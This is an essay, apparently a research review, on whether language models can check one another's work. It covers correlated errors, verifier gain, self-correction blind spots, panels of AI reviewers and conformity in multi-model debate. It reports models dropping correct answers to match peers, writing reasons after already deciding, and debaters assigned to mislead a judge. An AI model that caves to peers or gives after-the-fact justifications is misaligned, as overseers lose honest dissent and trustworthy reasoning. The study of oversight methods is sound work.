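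A single counterexample is enough to prove that code is faulty. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" does this for the "/safedir" function, but no number of correctly handled paths would prove the function safe. A critic that finds no fault may just not have tried an input that exposes one.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also argues informally that the gap should be especially large in creative work, because a good story has to be well made and new. Most readers can recognise a better story than they could write. But judgements of quality are approximate, so choosing the story a critic prefers raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good story.

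Finding a fault is only slightly easier than producing a right answer when checking means doing the task again. To check a six-digit sum, a model has to add the numbers, and to check a multiple-choice answer given only as a letter, it has to answer the question. A critique then takes about as much compute as another attempt, and the attempt can be counted directly in a vote.

Finding a fault can also be harder than producing a right answer. Suppose a long, eccentric program for sorting lists fails only on lists with more than a billion entries. A model that could immediately write a correct ten-line replacement might never find that fault, and comparing the two programs would help only if the model thought to try such a long list. On the hardest language-reasoning problems, Zhou and colleagues found verifiers that did worse than chance, so keeping only the answers they approved would have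 lowered accuracy. In cases like these, it is better to ask for a new answer than to ask for criticism of the old one.

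## Can similar models catch each other's errors?

A critic's value to a generator depends on how often it is right about the questions the generator gets wrong. A critic that judges answers well in general can still be no use if it makes the same mistakes as the generator.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choice. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they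 agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

In a few pairs, the models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. That rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate, while coming from the same company adds only two points. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company adds nearly seven points, and the same increase in accuracy adds five.

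Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different. Similar numbers would also appear if stronger models simply made fewer scattered mistakes. Suppose that 10 questions out of 100 contain a trap that makes every model pick the same wrong option. On the other 90, weak models err 40% of the time and strong models 10%, independently, with their errors spread evenly over three wrong options. Two weak models will then give the same wrong answer on about 61% of the questions they both miss, and two strong ones on about 94%. The strong models agree more because traps make up most of their remaining errors, not because they have copied each other's habits. An error in the answer key has the same effect as a trap, because two models that give the true answer are both marked wrong for the same answer.

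Shared errors distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, it overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever they matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

The same thing happens on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the panel knew nearly all the answers, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

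### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models, answering independently, each get all the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones. Each scores 70% overall. Somebody who knew only these scores would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the questions. This actually happens on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, and the extra 18 points come entirely from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

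Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a psychometric method to estimate each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then measured how much agreement those estimates left unexplained. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the estimates predicted.

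Jo and colleagues' second experiment gives a reason to doubt that the Helm models are as independent as they look. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models also looked almost independent, which is hard to believe given their similar designs and training data. The method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own mistakes. If all the models are alike, any question they all get wrong is counted as hard, so their shared weakness is mistaken for difficulty. As Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that the data can't yet show whether the Helm models are really independent or too similar for the method to detect the similarity.

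Nine models may all miss a question because it is hard or because they learned the same falsehood. A vote among them fails either way, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the question is hard for every model, adding one from another company won't help much.

### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as the right answer.

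Kohli computed the correlation r between the errors of each pair of models. It is 0 if one model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes follows from the way averages behave. Suppose each of n voters has errors with variance v, and each pair has correlation r. The average of their errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average over m independent voters has variance v/m. The two are equal when

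m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 9 and r = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and 9 / 4.128 is about 2.18. So the nine models carry roughly as much information as two independent ones. At the same correlation, doubling the panel to 18 would raise the figure only to 2.35, and no panel could exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

Condorcet's result implies large gains from nine independent voters, and Kohli simulated how well such voters would have done with the same individual error patterns. The table compares the simulated votes with the real ones, in percent, and includes three further tests: the same task with other sentences (SNLI), choosing the more plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and choosing the better of two replies (RewardBench).

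| Test | Effective votes | Vote of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best single model is a demanding comparison because identifying it requires grading all the models first. On the first task, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote still beat a randomly chosen model by 4.5 points on average. But unanimous answers deserve less trust than they usually get. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

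Kohli found that hard items accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. That seems to contradict Jo and colleagues, but the two papers measure difficulty differently. Kohli measures it by how much the human annotators disagreed, while Jo and colleagues infer it from the models' mistakes. If people find an item easy but nearly every model gets it wrong, Kohli would count it as a shared error, and Jo and colleagues would count it as a difficult question. Kohli's measure is more useful for deciding whether to add a person to the panel.

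Comparable panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favors people, because the right answer was defined as the one most annotators gave, so a mistake that most of them shared could not count as an error. The definition may also put the models at a disadvantage. On items that all nine models missed, about half of the mistakes were "contradiction" labels, and the models may have understood that word more broadly than the annotators did.

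Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But part of the correlation comes from the task itself, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

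Kohli's results suggest that mixing companies does little to fix the problem. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven companies was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine. Asking the models to reason in writing first also lowered the number, to 1.94. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when the method could use the right answers to set the weights.

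### Checking across model families

A critic has an easier job than a voter because it doesn't need a majority. On Kohli's first task, the average model is wrong on 32.5% of items. Two such models whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are both wrong on 0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675, or about 19%, of items. So when one is wrong, the other is right about 41% of the time, compared with 67.5% if their errors were independent. The correlation makes the second model less useful, but it could still be a valuable critic if somebody can check what it reports.

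*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested checking directly and proposed a measure called *verifier gain*, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right, whereas for a critic it was the share of reported faults that are real. The verifier in the earlier example reads 60 right and 40 wrong answers and accepts 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 54 out of 66, or 82%, and the generator's accuracy is 60%, so the gain is 22 percentage points. If the verifier shared most of the generator's misconceptions and accepted 36 of the wrong answers, its precision would fall to 54 out of 90, or 60%, and the gain would be zero, even though it would still accept 54 of the right answers.

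The gain is the improvement a user would get by asking the generator for new answers until the verifier accepted one, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on 144 pairs of models, but capped the number of attempts. Their formula predicted the measured improvement better with a cap of ten than with a cap of three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

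In the study, 37 open models solved problems from nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku and competition maths to social-science exams. Most of the verifier comparisons used 21 of these models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model from its family, and largest when the generator and verifier came from different families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

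Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed every error it can detect, a second check will find little.

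This account is plausible, but counting phrases can't establish it, since a model may write "wait" without rechecking anything. A comparison within the Qwen families gives the account some further support. Training these models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but more useful for checking other families' answers.

The advantage of using a verifier from a different family is also hard to separate from the effect of generator strength. A verifier can add at most 15 percentage points to the accuracy of a generator that is right 85% of the time, but up to 50 points to one that is right half the time. A strong model therefore has little room to improve on its own answers, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker and, as Zhou and colleagues found, make errors that are easier to detect. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted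 more wrong answers from generators whose written solutions resembled their own. But strong and weak models presumably write differently too, so that result doesn't separate family from strength either.

A different model family helped Lu and colleagues' verifiers a lot but Kohli's panel only a little. This may be because the biggest gain comes from using a second model at all, rather than one from a different company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Two answers from the same model had error correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the test, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs. So a second model's errors are usually less correlated with the first's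 than a second sample's would be, but which company made the model is a poor guide to how much less.

### Errors that models miss only in their own work

Before these experiments, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) argued that models couldn't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it. According to the summary in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the quality of a model's feedback suffers without "oracle labels", which reveal whether the answer was right. These labels make the task much easier, because a model that revises only the answers it knows are wrong can't spoil any right ones.

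A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To distinguish these cases, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the published example, the user asks for 1 + 1. The model corrects the user at some length when the user adds that the answer is 3, but when Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3", the model ends its reply there.

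The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of a model's ability to recover from errors that it loses when the error appears to be its own. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and from 28 of the same 100 in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't do extended reasoning. The errors ranged from trivial sums to real mistakes in multi-step maths solutions.

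Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised the share of problems that Microsoft's phi-4 answered correctly from 32.5% to 70.1%, close to the 70.7% scored by the version Microsoft trained to reason. The word gave the model no new knowledge, so the model must already have been able to correct many of these errors.

Tsui traces the habit to training data. In the example answers usually used to train non-reasoning models, the median answer contains no word like "wait" or "however" that might mark a change of mind. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median counts of such words are 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits Lu and colleagues' suggestion that these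 models check their work as they go.

These figures overstate what a change of role can do in practice, because the planted errors weren't really the model's own. A model that would never have said that 1 + 1 is 3 can obviously correct it. The errors a model does make are the ones it is most likely to get wrong in any role. Tsui also collected such errors in maths and factual claims, and showed them to the models that had made them as if they came from the user. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is far below 64.5%, although Tsui treats it as a lower limit on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch.

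Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose message contains the error from the effect of starting a new turn. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, but continues the same reply after an error in its own. This hardly matters for someone setting up a critic, since passing an answer to a second copy of the model changes both.

### Eight models reviewing 1,404 papers

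Scientific peer review is a harder test than multiple-choice questions because reviewers have to find the faults themselves. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

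Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other human reviewers' did, and Kimi K3's came closest. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. If one model does about as well as one reviewer, adding the other seven is like adding only one or two more reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

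The pooled reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Independent reviewers would have missed far fewer. If eight of them each noted just 30% of the weaknesses, together they would miss only about 6% (0.7^8).

These results measure agreement with people. Newsroom America points out that the main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they raised, and depends on automated assessments, which the researchers checked against human annotations. A weakness that one human reviewer noted might also be trivial or mistaken, and another reviewer might have left it out. So the 33% to 47% doesn't by itself show that people are better at finding faults. The evidence on correlation is stronger, because for that question Wei and colleagues compared the models directly with human reviewers.

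Individual AI reviews may be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the finding about panels, because eight excellent reviews that raise the same points are worth little more than one.

The overlap may arise partly because models focus on the same parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) finds that AI reviews draw heavily on the appendix for the weaknesses they list. If all the models on a panel do this, they may miss the same problems in the main text.

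Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out the missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

### Changing the role, the model or the evidence

The right remedy depends on why the generator missed the fault. If it has learned about symbolic links but didn't account for them when it wrote the "/safedir" function, it may be enough to have a fresh session of the same model review the function as a colleague's work.

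Changing the form of the question might also shift a model's errors a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest component of the judges' shared errors tracks how many of them missed each item. The second largest, about half the size, separates judges that compared two answers from judges that rated answers on a scale, even within one model family. Kohli found that rewording the prompt did not change the effective number of votes, but all nine models received the same wording each time, so the test did not measure the effect of mixing forms.

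Now suppose the model has wrongly learned that abspath() resolves symbolic links. A second copy will probably make the same mistake, whatever its role. A different model may not make that mistake, but it also has to be good at finding errors. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published articles and asked four models to review them. The best model detected 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. Someone who replaced the best model with the worst for variety would lose over two thirds of the detections.

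A user can cheaply test whether a new role is enough for a model to catch its own errors. The user can collect answers the model is known to have got wrong, show them to a fresh copy as somebody else's, and count how many it corrects, as Tsui did. The user can then show the same answers to a second model, which is worth paying for if it catches many more errors at a similar rate of false alarms.

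If nearly every model has the same false belief about abspath(), adding more models won't help, but running a short program that tests the function on a symbolic link will expose the hole. Somebody still has to think of testing a link, so running code is more reliable for correcting a shared false belief than for catching a case that all the models overlooked.

Other faults depend on facts that no model has seen. Whether the missing check is dangerous depends partly on who can create links inside "/safedir". That information isn't in the code, so a model would have to ask someone who knows the system.

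The same models can reach different verdicts when given new information. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, nine models read reviews and decided whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America, all nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The test favours the human reviews, since the conferences had relied on them, but it shows that nine similar models needn't all reach the same wrong verdict if their evidence comes from a different source.

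This suggests putting a model on a panel of people rather than on a panel of models. King and Worthington report that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, did this by adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In Wei and colleagues' study, a single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did. The first model on a human panel may therefore add nearly as much as another person would, whereas an eighth model on an all-AI panel adds very little.

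## What happens to disagreement once models read one another

Suppose seven models check the "/safedir" function, and four call it safe while three call it unsafe. The majority accepts the function, but the close vote gives the programmer a reason to look more closely. If the models then discuss the function and all call it safe, the programmer no longer has that reason. The loss may be acceptable if the discussion makes the verdicts more accurate.

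In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much less reliable a majority verdict is when the vote is close. Seven models from seven companies judged 600 short programs without seeing one another's verdicts, and Shu ran each program's full test suite to see which ones worked. The majority was right on 65.3% of the programs with a 4–3 vote and on 85.5% of the rest. The 98 programs with 4–3 votes were a sixth of the total but accounted for about a third of the majority's errors, so someone with time to check only 98 programs should check those.

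### One round of discussion

The seven models are verifiers, though Shu calls them judges. After the blind vote, each verifier read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. They did this three times. The table covers the 291 programs on which every verifier gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed | Majority right |
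|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Discussion corrected two of the majority's 24 errors and added none. In the blind vote, at least one verifier had dissented on 16 of the 24, leaving 8 unanimous errors. By the third round, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. In a smaller test on 141 maths problems, one round of discussion also raised unanimity, from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from 1 to 7.

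For these 291 programs, though, the lost warning was of little use. The blind vote was split on 176 of them, and the majority was wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with 7.0% of the 115 unanimous votes. Among all 600 programs, a 4–3 vote was a much better warning than dissent alone, but few of the programs with 4–3 votes are in the table.

Shu permanently dropped a program as soon as one verifier's reply contained no readable verdict. This removed 277 programs in the first round of discussion. The verifiers had been unusually divided on these programs, 31.1% of which had begun with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of the programs that stayed.

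The loss of programs between votes can badly distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The blind vote was unanimous on 25.0% of all 600 programs, and the next vote was unanimous on 93.8% of the 323 still in the test, an apparent rise of 69 points. But 38.7% of those 323 had been unanimous from the start, so the rise among them was actually 55 points. Shu avoids this error by following the same 291 programs throughout, but the results therefore describe fairly easy programs. One verifier, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, one round still raised unanimity from 55.4% to 95.3%, but that six-model panel had only 298 usable programs. How discussion affects the most contentious cases is still unknown.

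### How much of the agreement is conformity?

The verifiers could have agreed because they read good arguments, because they followed the majority, or because they thought again. To separate these explanations, Shu reran the first round in three other ways, each starting from the same blind verdicts. The table shows the results for the 280 programs that were usable in every version.

| What each verifier received | Unanimous votes |
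|---|---|
| Nothing (the blind vote) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Its peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Its peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Having the models look again without input from peers produced about 80% of the rise in agreement, so most of the rise may not be conformity. Showing them their peers' reasons as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 points, and Shu notes that the longer prompts might explain part of that.

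Shu gives two further figures to show that the verifiers conformed to their peers, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. One is that 96.3% of changed verdicts in the full discussion moved towards the majority of the verifier's peers. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a dissenter that changes its verdict for any reason joins the majority.

In the version with random verdicts, 89.5% of changes matched the random majority. But Shu made each random verdict "correct" with probability 0.82, so, excluding ties, the majority of six verdicts was "correct" about 99% of the time. The verifiers may have followed these labels or tended towards "correct" when they looked again.

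Some individual cases do look like conformity. One verifier had found a real bug but withdrew its objection, explaining, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

### Three copies of one model

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, designed their experiment to separate the effect of debate from the effect of reconsidering an answer. Three copies of a model answered 2,400 questions alone and then debated for three rounds. In the control, called *reflection*, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. They tested three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

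Reading one another had a larger effect here than in Shu's experiment. When the copies began with a 2–1 split, debate made them unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection did. In Shu's, discussion added about 1.3 times as many unanimous votes as a second look did. One possible reason is that Shu's verifiers always chose the most likely next word, while Batra and colleagues' models picked words partly at random, so copies kept varying when they reflected. The two experiments also used different models and questions.

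In both experiments, agreement rose much more than accuracy. Debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% and Gemma's by 1.2 points, compared with a vote on the first answers. Llama's rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, too little to rule out chance. These figures leave out questions with unreadable answers, which were most common in the first round. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have inflated debate's gain to about three points.

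Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection. Qwen's copies all gave the same wrong answer on 6.6% of questions after reflection and 9.8% after debate. For Llama, the shares were 11.8% and 19.2%. Across the three models, the increase over reflection was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. After debate, about nine in ten of Qwen's wrong majority answers were unanimous, so a user who checked only split votes would have missed those errors.

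When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When Qwen's or Llama's first majority was wrong, debate ended with all three copies giving that wrong answer 76% of the time. With reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

Some of the unanimous "errors" may be errors in the answer key. If a key is wrong and debate brings every copy to the true answer, the result is scored as a unanimous error. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models all missed 107 of 3,076 medical questions, and that at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of these. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 107 keys and judged 65 of them to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. A reviewing model may share the other models' mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the keys were at fault.

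### Answers that change before the reasons are written

Batra and colleagues also tested when a copy settles on its new answer. They took replies in which a copy had changed its answer, removed everything it had written after reading its peers, and made it answer immediately. If this forced answer matched its new answer, the copy had probably settled on it before writing any reasons.

| Model | Changes already settled, debate | Changes already settled, reflection |
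|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in roughly half or more of the cases where a model changed its mind during debate, the explanation in the transcript came after the decision. Someone who reads the transcript to learn the reason may find a justification that played no part in the change.

The peers' reasons could still have caused it, since a model can take in an argument without replying to it. The odds that Qwen would adopt a peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it saw only its peers' final answers, and by a factor of about 3.7 when it saw only their reasoning. But Batra and colleagues removed only the line with the final answer, so the reasoning may still have revealed it. Zhao and colleagues deleted every stated answer, and reasoning still influenced their models.

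The apparent author of a message also matters. Labelling a peer's text as the copy's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7. This fits Tsui's finding that models often fail to correct errors that appear to be their own.

### Which models give way

Debate would work better if models held on to answers they were confident in, at least where confident answers are more likely to be right. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern. The researchers paired seven open models on three tasks, such as detecting sarcasm. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and then decided again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and scored the change in the model's answers from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete shift to the peer's answer).

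Most pairs scored above 0.5. The model gemma-3-27b gave the same answer all ten times on at least 97% of items in every task when it worked alone, yet it was the easiest to sway, with average scores between 0.78 and 0.89. More consistent models tended to shift more. The scores varied about twice as much with the listener as with the persuader, and small models could often sway larger ones. In 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the listener became more attached to its original answer. The scores measure how far models moved, whether or not they moved towards the truth.

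*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used an experiment in which any change of answer was a mistake. A model first correctly answered a question such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

These rates depended heavily on whether the model could see its own first answer. When Ni and Zou hid it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, while Llama's rate fell from 90% to 71%. A programmer setting up a debate could easily treat showing or hiding that answer as a minor formatting choice.

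Ni and Zou also looked in the models' internal activity for the unstated step, here Spain. With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented that step, on average, while giving their peers' wrong answer. This doesn't show that the models still believed their original answers. Ni and Zou also let copies of a model debate freely and counted votes from this internal activity, which might have recovered lost votes. For every model, the first-round result was less accurate than a count of the stated answers.

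A model's wrong verdict can also mislead a peer that was right. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that checked answers against a reference solution. The best debate among three copies of one model scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for that model alone. The best debate among different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member, although using that member alone would require knowing in advance which one it was. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other models little to examine, so a confident mistake spreads easily.

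### Saving the first answers and checking them

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to save each model's first answer before it reads any others. This takes almost no effort and overturns no right answers. The models can still debate afterwards, and people can use the first vote to see which questions to check. Shu's controls suggest also saving the answers before asking for a second look.

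An outside check can then settle some of the doubtful cases. Shu's check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, and the result replaced one verifier's vote. Replacing one of seven votes can reverse only a 4–3 result, and only if the new vote replaces one from the majority and goes the other way.

Shu replaced each of the seven votes in turn on all 291 programs, for 2,037 substitutions per round. On the blind votes, eight substitutions changed the result, all of them corrections and all on the same two programs. After each round of discussion, no substitution changed the result. Shu concludes that the check should come before the models read one another or take a second look.

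The evidence for that rule is thin because it comes from two programs. Discussion also corrected two programs. If they were the same two, the later checks may have had no effect partly because discussion had already fixed those errors.

One vote in seven is also a strange weight for a test result. The tests come from the suite that defines which programs are right, so a program that fails one is wrong even if all seven verifiers accept it. A pass is weaker evidence, because a bug may show up only in the other four fifths of the tests.

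Shu also tried letting the test result overrule the panel. When the test could overrule only close votes taken before discussion, it corrected the verdicts on two programs and overturned no right ones. When it could overrule any vote after discussion, it corrected one verdict and overturned two right ones, presumably rejections of faulty programs that happened to pass the sample. Letting only failed tests overrule the panel would prevent such reversals, and the check would work even on a unanimous vote. So whether the check comes before or after discussion matters most when the check is unreliable or too expensive to run on everything, because people then need the disagreement to decide where to use it.

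### Overturning a majority

Many questions have no test that can settle them, so someone has to judge from the debate itself whether the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies each answered 1,754 questions alone and then debated for two rounds. They ended split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, about one in four.

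He and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict when the minority was right. The trees used 22 features of the debate, such as how often models changed position, how often they endorsed each side's reasoning, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. The table compares this method with simpler rules, and with Shu's two ways of letting a test overrule the panel.

| Rule | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
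|---|---|---|
| Test result overrules close votes, before discussion (Shu, 291 programs) | 2 | 0 |
| Test result overrules any vote, after discussion (Shu, 291 programs) | 1 | 2 |
| Decision trees overrule 2–1 votes (He and colleagues, 1,754 questions) | 39 | 9 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides 2–1 votes (He and colleagues) | 70 | 94 |
| The minority always wins 2–1 votes (He and colleagues) | 175 | 511 |

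The decision trees raised accuracy by 1.7 points, from 74.3% to about 76%. GPT-4o corrected more errors but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. When it sided with the minority, it was right 43% of the time, well above the 25.5% expected from choosing splits at random but below the 50% needed to break even. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat too high, because He et al. chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks using the same predictions they then scored. With a single cut-off for all six, also chosen this way, the gain was 1.1 points. Training the method also requires a few hundred split votes with known answers.

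Far more disagreement survived here than in Shu's experiment, perhaps because He and colleagues gave the models different roles and instructed one to resist conformity. But a split final vote did not always mean that the majority's answer was less reliable. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, their figures imply that the majority was right about as often on split votes (129 of 150, or 86%) as on unanimous ones (152 of 182, or 84%).

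### A model with the job of objecting

A procedure can also add disagreement instead of preserving it. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a team of models for clinical questions and assigned one of them, the Catfish Agent, to object when the others agree too readily. It objects more forcefully when the agreement looks stronger, and it can stay silent if it finds no problem. A moderator makes the final decision.

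In one example, a woman 28 weeks pregnant had a possible blood clot in her lungs. The moderator first chose a CT scan of the lung arteries. The Catfish Agent objected that this would expose the fetus to radiation. The moderator then switched to the expected answer, a V/Q scan, which is another test for clots. In another case, the moderator ignored the agent's objection and kept a wrong answer.

On difficult questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a team of GPT-4o models scored 36% without the Catfish Agent and 50% with it. The share of medium-difficulty cases in which the team agreed without discussion fell from 61.8% to 17.1%. That drop is unsurprising, since the agent's role is to speak up. The gain in accuracy is more impressive, but it is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many right answers the objections overturned.

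The choice of questions also favours an objector. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), which describes the test set, defines difficult questions as those that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the full MedQA but 32.2% on its difficult questions, so an objector had few right answers to overturn.

The break-even condition for a debate between two copies applies here too. Objections raise GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult questions only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than about 0.5 times the share of right answers they overturn. On the full exam, it must be more than about 7.5 times. An objector that corrected wrong answers and overturned right ones at the same rate would therefore raise accuracy on the difficult questions and lower it on the full exam.

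## Does assigned opposition help a judge find the truth?

The Catfish Agent can stay silent when it finds no problem. A debater in a judged debate usually can't, because it is assigned one answer to defend. If that answer is wrong, the debater's job is to mislead the judge. A debate is worth holding only if the other side's replies help the judge more than the misleading arguments hurt.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

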